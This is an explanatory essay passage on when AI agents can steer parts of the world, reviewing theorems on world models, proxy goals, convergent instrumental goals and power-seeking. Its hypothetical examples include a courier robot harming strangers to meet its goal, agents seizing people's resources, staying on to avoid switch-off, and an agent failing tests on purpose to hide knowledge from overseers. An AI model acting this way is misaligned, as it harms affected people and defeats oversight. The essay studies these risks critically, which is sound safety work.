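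This kind of inquiry chooses between possibilities that the model already contains. The booking system wasn't one of them, so this kind of inquiry alone couldn't discover it. But an agent can represent that something keeps delaying the lift without representing what it is. "The cause of the delays" is then a placeholder, and finding that cause can become a goal like any other. The courier might watch the lift, ask a porter or read the manual. An agent with web search can look for the manual and use it in its next plan.

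Chu and colleagues require a system that revises its own model to trace a failed prediction to its cause, store the correction in a reusable form, and test it before relying on it. They don't count a temporary note in a prompt. But such a note is enough when judging an agent's reach, because an agent that reads about a booking system can cancel a booking ten minutes later.

Some developers are building agents whose world models grow. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* describes a system that can look up similar past situations, along with the action taken in each and what happened next, and make new predictions by analogy. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that data from real-world interaction should improve the world model as well as the agent.

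Growth also has limits, because an agent can't learn what its sensors can't detect or what its class of possible models can't express. It also has no reason to investigate something it has no inkling of, though it may still discover it by chance. Demski and Garrabrant discuss agents that occasionally take an action they wouldn't have chosen, and note that this may be the only way to get data on some actions. A courier that sent random messages might discover the booking system without ever having wondered about the lift.

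The claim still holds when the model grows, but only for a particular time. The courier's possible targets this morning depend on its current model, but by the end of the month it may have learned enough to aim at far more. An inspector who found no booking system in the first model would have been right about the courier's reach that day, but wrong to conclude that the bookings were safe.

### Plans that work only in the model

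A model can also contain things that the world doesn't. If the courier's floor plan shows a twelfth floor and the building has eleven, the courier may set off for a place that doesn't exist.

More searching can make the effects of errors in a world model worse. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* gives the example of strong chess engines playing each other. Sometimes both engines rate themselves slightly ahead, though at least one must be wrong. Each engine heads for positions that it rates highly, so the game tends to drift towards positions where their ratings disagree. The essay predicts something similar when one agent searches hard for a solution to a difficult problem. The agent may find a plan that works in its model but not in the world.

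A more thorough search can make an agent less likely to succeed if its model overrates a bad plan. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans. Of these, 999 have a 0.5 chance of success, and the model rates them correctly. The last has a 0.1 chance, but the model rates it at 0.9. An agent that considers ten plans at random has only a 1% chance of including the bad one, so its overall chance of success is just under 0.5. An agent that considers all 1,000 will always choose the bad plan, so its chance of success is 0.1.

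Readers of the essay suggested remedies: an agent can test the doubtful part of a plan before committing to the rest, or notice halfway through that something has gone wrong and think again. But the essay also raises the possibility that an agent might know about a mistake in its model and see nothing to gain from fixing it, because it uses that same model to decide whether to make the correction.

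If anything, errors like these show that an agent's real reach is smaller than its model suggests, not that it extends beyond the model. They refute only the strong claim that an agent can steer whatever it can represent. A treasure hunter who digs up half a town looking for gold that was never there still damages the town, so such errors don't guarantee safety.

### AIXI, an agent that considers every computable world

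AIXI, proposed by Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical ideal of an agent whose model leaves out as little as possible. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce. Each environment's starting probability is the chance that a universal computer would produce it when fed a program made of coin flips. A given n-bit program has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and a 20-bit program about 1 in a million. AIXI revises the probabilities of environments as it receives observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward.

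AIXI's predictions come with a guarantee. If a program of n bits gives the observations x a probability of P(x), then AIXI's own probability for them, M(x), satisfies

M(x) ≥ 2⁻ⁿ × P(x)

AIXI's total prediction error, measured in bits of surprise, never exceeds that of any n-bit program it considers by more than n bits, however long AIXI runs. The guarantee for its actions is weaker. Demski and Garrabrant report that all existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume that its real environment is one of those it considers.

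With a model like this, the claim about reach sets hardly any limit on what an agent could use as a means. But Dovetail notes that the AIXI framework treats reward as a fixed part of what the agent observes, so AIXI aims only at receiving reward, and everything else in the world matters to it only as a means to that.

Even this model leaves out AIXI itself. AIXI considers only worlds that a program could produce, but to choose an action it has to weigh infinitely many programs, a calculation no program can complete. A world containing AIXI is therefore not one it considers. It treats itself as outside the world, connected to it by an input channel and an output channel. It could represent a computer on a desk, but not as the thing making its decisions. Under the claim, an agent of this kind couldn't aim to change its own reasoning, although it could aim at nearly anything else.

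### Agents smaller than their world

Real agents are smaller than the world they belong to. Demski and Garrabrant call them embedded agents. A complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would already be as big as the agent, leaving no room for the rest of the world. An embedded agent's model therefore has to leave things out, however good the engineering. The Shanghai team includes this limit in its definition of a world model as a compressed account of physical processes, built with finite computing resources.

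An agent can leave detail out of its world model without losing reach. People move tables without representing the atoms in them, because the high-level concept "table" drops nearly all the detail but keeps what they need to carry one through a door. If the model leaves out a whole domain, as a chess engine's leaves out the computer it runs on, that domain is outside the agent's reach.

Because of these omissions, an agent can also keep gathering evidence without its model getting any closer to the truth. The standard account of learning from evidence assumes that one of the agent's starting hypotheses is true, but an embedded agent may not have room for the true one. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, when the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds never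 settle, and the agent will at some point be almost certain of one hypothesis and later almost certain of the other. Demski and Garrabrant list this endless oscillation as one possible failure, along with badly calibrated probabilities and mistakes about what causes what.

Some things are hard to represent accurately because the model is part of what it describes. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, somebody has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will see the map and deliberately choose a different route, so no map they see can be accurate. An agent faces much the same problem when people can read its forecasts and want them to fail.

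### When the concepts change

Sometimes a better model replaces the concepts used to state the agent's goal, instead of just adding new ones. The objects the agent values then do not exist in the better model. Demski and Garrabrant, citing a 2011 work by de Blanc, call this an ontological crisis.

Suppose a warehouse agent has to keep 100 boxes of a drug in stock, and its model treats every box with a blue label as the same drug. It then learns that two different drugs share the label, one for the heart and one for sleep. Its utility function depended on the number of blue-labelled boxes, but its new model no longer groups those boxes as one drug. The agent could keep counting them together, count only the heart drug, or stock 100 boxes of each. The old goal doesn't settle which it should do, because it was defined in a model that didn't distinguish the two drugs.

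One possible repair is to work out, for each state s in the new model, which states o of the old model it might have looked like, and then average their old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σₒ P(o | s) × U_old(o)

In the warehouse, the old model did not distinguish between mixtures of 100 blue boxes, so each mixture gets the same utility as before. The agent would accept 100 boxes of sleeping pills and no heart medicine. The formula gives a definite answer, but not the one a pharmacist would want. It also requires someone to supply P(o | s), the translation between the two models. If the goal had been to keep a village free of evil spirits, and the new model contained only bacteria, it is hard to say what the translation would be.

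People seem to cope with some changes of this kind. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that learning new physics doesn't upset our values because everything humans value exists only in high-level models. For example, people still want tables after learning that tables are made of atoms. Demski and Garrabrant leave open what happens when the high-level concepts themselves change, as in the warehouse.

After such a change, an agent may be able to steer more than before. The warehouse agent can now order each drug separately, which it couldn't plan to do when it saw only blue boxes. But to predict what it will order from its old goal, we also need to know how it translated that goal into its new concepts.

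## Whether success at many goals requires a world model

A courier that follows the fixed rule "take the lift" can deliver parcels to the top floor without a world model. If a system could succeed at a wide range of goals without one, the claim about reach would not cover some of the most capable systems people might build. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought this was possible. In a 1991 paper he proposed that the world is its own best model, and that simple loops between perception and action could produce all intelligent behaviour. Dovetail argues that success at a wide range of goals does require a world model, but its informal argument implies only that a reliable system needs some internal state that differs between environments. Several mathematical results imply more than this.

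### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps part of the world within limits, as a thermostat does. The title states almost everything Dovetail's argument needs, but the proof supports much less.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) says that Conant and Ashby's proof is actually about agents that make their environment as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, such an agent must have a deterministic policy, one that always responds to the same situation in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpreted these fixed responses as a model, but a deterministic policy can ignore its environment. For example, a heater with its switch jammed on may keep a greenhouse above freezing all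 winter, but nobody could learn about the weather by watching it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the theorem doesn't cover good regulators that are "unnecessarily complex". They prove a repaired version. Whenever a system succeeds at regulating something, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment, and these beliefs change sensibly as the system's sensors register new information. However, the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. The jammed heater has only one internal state, so an observer can give it only one belief, which never changes. This version is sound, but it doesn't help much in judging an agent's reach.

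### Goals and failure rates

Richens and colleagues get a stronger result by requiring success at many goals instead of one. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes which state it is in. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with some probability P, which stays the same over time. They define a world model as an approximation to all of these probabilities. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and that it can get from any state to any other.

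The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, called subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also allow alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine through a series of steps, each of which has to work, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, the robot should look for the engineer.

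The agent is anything that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Richens and colleagues require only that, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If the best possible maintenance robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.5 must succeed at least 40% of the time. They don't assume that the agent plans or has a utility function.

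### How one action reveals a probability

The proof is a recipe for working out P from the agent's choices. Suppose that when the courier presses the call button in the lobby, the lift comes with probability 0.7. To extract this number, an examiner picks a whole number k and gives the courier a goal with two alternatives:

- raise the left arm, then press the button on 25 visits to the lobby, with the lift coming at most k times
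- raise the right arm, then press the button on 25 visits to the lobby, with the lift coming more than k times

The courier can't influence how often the lift comes, so it can improve its chances only by picking the likelier alternative at the start. The arm it raises shows which one it picked. If k is 5, more than 5 arrivals is almost certain, so a perfect courier raises its right arm. If k is 24, it raises its left.

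A perfect courier switches arms when the examiner raises k to the median number of arrivals. Here the median is 18, because the chance of at most 17 arrivals is 0.488 and the chance of at most 18 is 0.659. The recipe subtracts a half from 18 and divides by the 25 presses, which gives 17.5/25 = 0.7.

A less competent courier may switch at a different number, but δ limits the difference. With δ = 0.5, the courier can only pick an alternative that is at least half as likely as the other. At k = 16 the chances are 0.32 for the left arm and 0.68 for the right, so it must raise the right. At k = 19 they are 0.81 and 0.19, so it must raise the left. It therefore has to switch at 17, 18 or 19, and the examiner's estimate is 0.66, 0.70 or 0.74. So the examiner can estimate the probability to within 0.04 even if the courier is only guaranteed to succeed half as often as the best possible one.

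The examiner can recover the whole model from the goals and the agent's actions by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome. This is the reverse of planning, which uses a model and a goal to find actions.

### How accurate the model has to be

Each press in the example takes two subgoals, one for pressing the button in the lobby and one for the result. Raising an arm adds another, so 25 presses make a goal of depth 51. For a general depth n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

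|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 51 and δ = 0.5, the denominator is 50 × 0.5 = 25. For an event with P = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/25), or about 0.14. The bound is conservative. For the lift, it allows an error of 0.13, but the true limit was 0.04.

Greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9, guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate, would have the same bound if that guarantee held for goals up to depth 251. So an agent can fail most of the time at very long goals and still have to encode an accurate model.

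For rare events the guarantee is much weaker. If P = 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.028, nearly three times the probability. If each press of the button has a 1% chance of jamming a door lock on the floor below, the chance of no jams in 25 presses is 0.78, so a perfect courier bets on "at most k jams" for every k. It would make the same bets if it believed that the button never jammed the lock, or that it did so 2% of the time. These goals therefore don't require the courier to know that the button can jam the lock.

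Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or competence need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) describes a similar unevenness, where an agent needs high accuracy only on the transitions that decide whether it succeeds. That may be enough for the agent, but it probably leaves out some transitions that matter to other people, such as a door jamming with someone behind it.

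### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the recipe in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. Then they tried to recover the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table gives the average error for some of the combinations.

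| Steps of experience | Goal depth setting 10 | Goal depth setting 50 | Goal depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every amount of experience, the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's bound, which requires a limited failure rate on every goal, does not apply to them. The recipe still worked, and the average error fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth at which agents kept their average shortfall to 4%. Agents that could handle goals four times as deep therefore gave about half the error. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, asking about much longer goals barely improved the estimate, presumably because they had little more knowledge to reveal.

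However, the researchers had built these agents with an explicit world model, which the recipe had no access to. The experiment therefore tests the recipe, not whether an agent built without a model will develop one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) has some evidence on that question from Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The researchers trained agents without an explicit model on only four goals, all about the position of the arm's fingertip, and extracted a model from the agents. A new policy trained on the extracted model performed nearly as well as possible on all three test tasks. When they varied the size of the network, better agents almost always had more accurate models (a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error). The relationship is strong, but it comes from one simple arm, and a larger network could improve both performance and model accuracy without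 either causing the other.

Richens and colleagues hope that overseers could use such methods to extract a capable agent's model and check its plans for safety. Examiners could also use them to assess an agent's reach. But the recipe in the proof would be far too slow for this. Even the small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and a room with 30 light switches has more than a billion states. The recipe can also underestimate the knowledge of an agent that plans badly, because it uses only the agent's choices. It also relies on the agent trying to achieve the goals it is given, so an agent that failed on purpose could hide what it knows.

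### Agents that look only one step ahead

The error bound is uninformative for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about myopic agents, which pursue only outcomes that follow immediately from their first action. Even if such an agent always chooses optimally, its choices place no limit on what any single transition probability could be.

Suppose the lobby has two call buttons, and both bring the lift with the same probability. Pressing either one is then the best choice, whether that probability is 1% or 99%. To choose the left button, a myopic courier only needs to know that no other button is better. An examiner who watches the courier press it can't rule out that the two buttons are equally good, and so can't rule out any value for either button's probability.

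The goals with 25 presses are different because the two arms lead to bets on how often the same button works, so the agent has to compare a probability with a number, not just rank its actions. This also helps explain the problem with the good regulator theorem. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a trivial or constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails once a task takes several coordinated steps. Whether a short horizon also narrows an agent's reach is a separate question, because an agent that doesn't need a model may still have one.

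### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and that it sees the whole state of its environment. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes (2026), a researcher at Dovetail, removes both assumptions. Cifuentes first shows that randomising doesn't stop an agent's choices from revealing its environment, provided δ is below 0.5. The proof needs this limit because a courier that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would always do at least half as well as possible, and its choices would reveal nothing.

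Randomising weakens the guarantee. For P = 0.5, depth 51 and δ = 0.25, the bound is about 0.22 for agents that choose at random, compared with 0.12 for agents that don't. Cifuentes finds this reasonable, since a random method often requires less understanding of a problem than a deterministic one. For example, a fast random test for whether a number is prime uses only well-known facts, while the corresponding deterministic test relies on deeper mathematics.

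Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't have to be competent at such complicated goals. A goal like "exactly 12 arrivals in 25 presses" allows more than five million orders of successes and failures, and the original proof treats each order as a separate alternative. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, such as "the lift comes three times in a row" or "the lift fails to come on a single press". If the lift comes with probability 0.7, the chances are 0.34 and 0.30, so a perfect courier bets on the three arrivals. If the examiner asks for four arrivals in a row instead, the chance of that is only 0.24, so the courier bets on the failure. These two choices are enough to show that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72. For deterministic agents, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n as the goals get longer.

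The result about hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that, after its first choice, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. The courier therefore needs knowledge only to decide which arm to raise. If it then wanders blindly around the building, it will eventually have pressed the button in the lobby 25 times, and the goal has no deadline. The goal also refers to what really happens, so the courier can achieve it without ever finding out that it has.

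The result depends on these features of the goals. Cifuentes suggests that it might fail if agents lost something by taking longer. It does fail if the goals are about what the agent observes instead of the real states, since an agent that always sees the same thing could achieve such goals without knowing anything about the world.

This explanation also shows how much the original theorem assumes. An agent that can find its way to the lobby and back may still be bad at betting on how often a lift comes. The theorem covers only agents that do well at both, including at goals nobody would normally give them.

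### What an agent has to remember

Nayebi handles hidden information by having the agent bet on what it will observe after a given series of actions. The agent may randomise its bets, and it can fail some of them completely because only its average performance has to be good. Suppose the courier believes it has an 80% chance of seeing the lift arrive. If it bets on the lift 90% of the time and against it 10%, it wins 74% of its bets, which is 7.5% below the best possible rate of 80%. An agent with a small average shortfall must therefore rarely bet the wrong way, except when the two outcomes are almost equally likely.

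An examiner learns less from such bets than from the goals with 25 presses. A perfect agent makes the same bet whether the chance is 60% or 90%, and Nayebi proves that even the full set of these bets doesn't, in general, determine the agent's predictions. To recover them, the examiner also has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers a lottery with a 70% chance of winning to a bet on the lift, it thinks that bet has less than a 70% chance of winning.

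Nayebi's theorem about memory follows from the same kind of bet. Suppose the lift normally comes 90% of the time, but on some mornings a porter tells the courier that it is broken, and then it comes only 10% of the time. Two hours later, the courier faces the same closed doors in both cases. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two kinds of morning, it has to bet the same way on both. Whatever mixture of bets it uses, its average shortfall across the two is at least 44%. A courier that does better must have remembered something about what the porter said.

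The theorem shows that the agent must keep track of what it can't currently see, at least where this changes a confident bet. But Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. If a courier does equally well at all its tasks whether or not it notices the door lock, it doesn't have to represent the lock.

### New goals and new environments

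All of these results keep the environment fixed and change the goal. Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier studied the reverse case in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, keeping the goal fixed and changing something in the environment. They prove that an agent which makes nearly the best decision after any of a large set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, one that represents which things cause which. For small failure rates, the model's error is proportional to the failure rate.

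Richens and colleagues combine the two results to show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a light beside the lift goes out whenever the lift is broken, and the courier can't touch the light. A fault in the lift might switch off the light, or the light might be part of the lift's safety circuit, so that the lift stops when the bulb fails. Both explanations can give the same probabilities for what the courier sees next, so a courier that knows only those probabilities can pursue any goal in this building equally well under either.

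Now a caretaker removes the bulb. If faults in the lift switch off the light, the lift still works and the courier should use it. If the lift depends on the bulb, the courier should take the stairs. The old probabilities can't determine which choice is right because they are consistent with either direction of causation.

This agrees with Wentworth's suggestion that giving an agent a new goal should usually be easier than giving it a new environment. His argument was about the shortcuts that make a search fast, while the theorems are about what the agent has to know, however fast it is. An agent that can pursue almost any goal in its training environment may still misjudge what its actions will do when that environment changes.

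The causal theorem also makes strong assumptions. One is that the agent's decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that its success depends on, as when someone predicts the weather. This excludes most of what a courier does, although *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to series of decisions that do have this influence. In all of these theorems, the agent also receives a label that identifies its task or environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies agents without that label, which have only their own history to rely on and so must store any knowledge of the world in memory.

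### From competence to reach

The theorems give Dovetail's argument a firmer basis. In the setting that Richens and colleagues study, an agent's guaranteed competence over long goals is limited by what it has learned about the world. If the courier's choices don't depend on how the booking system works, nobody can guarantee that the courier will do well at the full range of long goals that involve bookings. It could still achieve a few of them by luck or by a fixed rule.

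The household experiment by Che and colleagues, in which training made a model better at chores but worse at predicting, doesn't contradict this. That model still failed in about two thirds of its attempts, and it never had to make a choice that depended on exactly how often heating an apple works.

The title of the paper by Richens and colleagues uses "contain" in a weak sense, meaning that someone could calculate the model from the agent's choices. The theorem applies to any mechanism that makes the right choices, including Altair's imaginary lookup table, which never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model exists, not that the agent uses it. Brooks could therefore still be right that capable agents don't need a separate part that works as a model, but he would be wrong if he meant that they don't need the information a model contains. Dovetail's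 definition of an agent also requires a process that uses the model to choose actions. That competence makes search and represented values likely is still a conjecture.

The agents in these theorems also have no goals of their own. Someone else supplies each goal, and an agent could be competent at every goal up to depth 51 without preferring any of them. In that respect they resemble Wentworth's general-purpose search, which accepts any goal it is given, and their reach at any time depends on who gives them goals.

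Having a good model isn't enough for wide reach either. Richens and Everitt prove a converse to their theorem, showing that an accurate causal model contains enough information to work out good decisions after any of the changes they consider. But an agent still needs enough computing time, and actions that can affect the outcome. Richens and colleagues assume it has such actions by letting it get from any state to any other, which also means it can recover from any mistake. A real courier may have an excellent model of a vault it can't open. It can also drop a vase or run into its own off switch, and then no sequence of its actions will restore the earlier state.

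## When wide reach is dangerous: capabilities and values

Wide reach isn't harmful in itself. A hospital manager steers staffing, medicines, money and building work, and patients are usually better off for it. According to Dovetail, how dangerous an agent is depends on its capabilities and values as well as its reach. The courier example shows how the three combine once we include the harm to the stranger.

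### Changing one thing at a time

The courier robot can cancel a stranger's lift booking, which raises its chance of delivering a parcel by noon from 0.7 to 0.95. Suppose people value the delivery at 1, as the robot does, but also count the stranger's loss as 0.5. Taking the lift without cancelling is then worth 0.7 to people, and cancelling is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. When the robot learned about the booking system, its score rose by 0.25 and the value of its work to people fell by 0.25.

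The first courier in the table is the harmful one. Each of the others differs from it in one respect.

| Courier | Choice | Its own score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about bookings, can cancel them, ignores the stranger | Cancels | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Doesn't know about bookings | Takes the lift | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Has a link that can call the lift but not change bookings | Takes the lift | 0.7 | 0.7 |
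| Counts the stranger's loss as 0.5 | Takes the lift | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Any one of these changes protects the stranger, but some protect for longer than others. Ignorance lasts only until the robot works out why the lift is late. A missing permission lasts until someone grants it, or until the robot persuades a passer-by to cancel the booking. Considerate values keep working as the robot learns more, but only against the harms they cover, so an agent that can steer more needs values that cover more. If the robot later learned that a fire alarm empties the lifts, its concern for people with bookings wouldn't stop it from setting one off and sending office workers out into the rain.

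Wide reach also makes an agent with good values more useful. If the stranger were in no hurry and the loss counted only 0.1, cancelling would be worth 0.85 to people, and the robot's better model would have done some good.

### A goal that leaves something out

No designer can list everything an agent might affect. In practice, an agent often has a proxy goal, which captures only part of what people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when pursuing such a goal leaves people worse off than before.

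Their model describes the world by L attributes, and people's utility U increases with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, stops the attributes from all rising together, because C also increases with each of them. The agent's proxy goal depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The agent keeps changing the world to do better on this proxy until it can improve no further.

One of their examples is a system that ranks posts on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers give the system a goal that includes only revenue and engagement. If the attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6 and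 can't fall below zero, the system might pass through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As long as any well-being remains, the system can give up a little of it and use the attention this frees to raise revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its lowest possible value. A tester who stopped watching at the middle stage, when both scores had risen, would wrongly conclude that the goal was good.

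Their main theorem identifies when the result is disastrous. Suppose that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Then, whichever attributes its goal includes, the agent will eventually push utility below any given level, provided that some attribute missing from the goal can get bad enough. In the ranking example, diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, so the damage stops at 14.1. The condition about pushing too far is also necessary, because without it an agent could pursue some proxy goal to the limit without ruining people.

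The theorem depends on competition for shared resources. The stranger and the parcel both need the lift, so helping one can hinder the other, but a second lift might remove the conflict. The theorem also assumes that the agent can affect every attribute and never runs out of ability. A weaker ranking system might get no further than the middle stage, where people are better off than they were at the start. But the system can destroy well-being without representing it, since the missing attributes can fall as a side effect.

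### Resources from places the agent doesn't care about

An agent can also have reason to interfere in places that make no difference to its goal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the world into regions. The agent acts in each region separately, and its total utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions. The regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, which determine what it can do.

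An agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its utility. Such an agent may still be able to take resources from the region without any lasting loss and use them to do better elsewhere than it could without them. If so, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan includes taking resources from that region.

In their simplest example, each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about. It can burn a symbol, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent's own region is 0000 and people live in a region that is 1010. If the agent leaves people alone, it has to burn two of its own symbols to turn the other two into 1s, and scores 2. If it burns the four symbols in the human region, it can turn all four of its own into 1s and score 4.

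Caring a little about people may not help. If each 1 in the human region were worth a quarter of a point to the agent, leaving that region alone would score 2.5, but burning it would score 4. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent will take a region's resources whenever the gain from them elsewhere exceeds the most the region could matter to it. Caring a lot may not help either, if the agent cares about the wrong thing. If each 1 in the human region were worth two points, the agent would fill the region with 1s, even if the people there needed the 0s.

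Some critics argued that a powerful AI would ignore people because space holds far more energy than the Earth. Others thought it would prefer to trade. In this model, abundance elsewhere isn't enough to protect people, because the agent can take resources from both places. It leaves people alone only if it would lose more than it gained by taking their resources, and it trades only while trade gains it more than force would. Both comparisons depend on the agent's capabilities, so a courier has more reason to ask to use the lift if a guard can easily switch it off.

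The model also assumes a highly capable agent that knows exactly what each action does and always finds an optimal plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that real agents must rely on approximations, and that their model can't determine when a limited agent would begin to act this way. The model also assumes that the agent has wide reach. A chess engine is just as indifferent to people, but it takes nothing from them because it can only choose chess moves.

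### The argument from instrumental convergence

Resources help with many different goals. So do staying in operation, gathering information and, for some agents, improving their own reasoning. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the tendency of many final goals to favour the same intermediate steps. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats most of these steps as ways to gain power, meaning the ability to influence what happens. He also explains how they fit into an argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic. With the assumption about reach added, the argument is:

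1. Power is useful for most of the final goals an agent could have.
2. A capable agent's world model includes ways to gain power, and its search can find them.
3. Intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goals, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis.
4. Giving an agent the goals its designers intend is difficult, and so is checking that they have succeeded.
5. Designers therefore can't be confident, before they release a capable agent, that it won't seek power.
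6. A power-seeking agent with superhuman abilities could be catastrophic, because it might disempower people, achieve terrible final goals or use terrible means.

Dovetail's claim about reach supports the premise that the agent can find ways to gain power. Tarsney defends only the premise that power is useful, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

The best-known theorems about that premise come from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. As Tarsney describes their setting, an agent moves forever through a finite set of states and collects rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. To work out what is true of "most" goals, Turner and colleagues treat all ways of assigning the same rewards to the states as equally likely.

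In a simplified case, an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the four states is equally likely to be its favourite. The agent therefore does better by staying on for three quarters of possible goals, even though none of them has to include survival as an end in itself.

Tarsney extends this reasoning to a wider class of decisions. If one choice leaves open every prospect that another does, and some more, an agent with a randomly drawn goal is more likely to pick the first. If the first choice extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to pick it, and would even accept a small risk to do so.

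### From theorems to predictions

These results don't show how often real agents will seek power. Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the earlier theorems don't support the worries about catastrophe people draw from them. According to Tarsney, J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some intermediate goals are convergent but doesn't count power among them. Gallow also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful, but gaining real power usually means sacrificing something. The courier might gain power by becoming the building's manager, but it would miss the noon deadline.

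Tarsney agrees that real choices usually close off some options while opening others. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. In a case with four possible outcomes, for example, a veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

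| Agent's goal | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | Chance of a good outcome with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Get one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent chooses the veto if it wants to avoid one outcome and the boost if it wants to bring one about. Which option gives it more power depends on its goal, so we can't predict the choice from power alone.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it could gain almost complete control, because the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would suit both agents in the table. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute power than about agents in a world like the present one. When an agent has many strong rivals, seeking power is risky and can rule out other things the agent might want.

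It also matters which goals are counted. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* considers most goals with a short description, while Tarsney considers goals drawn at random without favouring any outcome. Training doesn't draw goals in either way, and it might produce an aversion to power or a stronger tendency to seek it than a random goal would. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason to test for power-seeking, but estimating how likely it is requires evidence about the goals that training produces.

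### How closely values must match

Dovetail does not specify how closely an agent's values must match people's to be "sufficiently aligned". One view is that small errors can be fatal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject any plan to build powerful autonomous agents that maximise goals missing some of the complexity of human values. The theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives this view some support because omitting a single attribute from an agent's goal can be enough to ruin people.

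But leaving something out of a goal can do much more harm than giving it slightly the wrong weight. A courier that ignored strangers altogether would cancel a hundred bookings for the slightest improvement. Suppose instead that the courier counts a stranger's loss as 0.3 when people count it as 0.5. It would cancel a booking only to gain more than 0.3, so it would leave the booking alone for a gain of 0.25. On a day when the lift had only a 0.55 chance of coming, it would cancel, a small mistake that brings about a result worth 0.45 to people instead of 0.55. It would also never harm more than three strangers for one parcel, because four losses of 0.3 add up to more than a whole delivery is worth.

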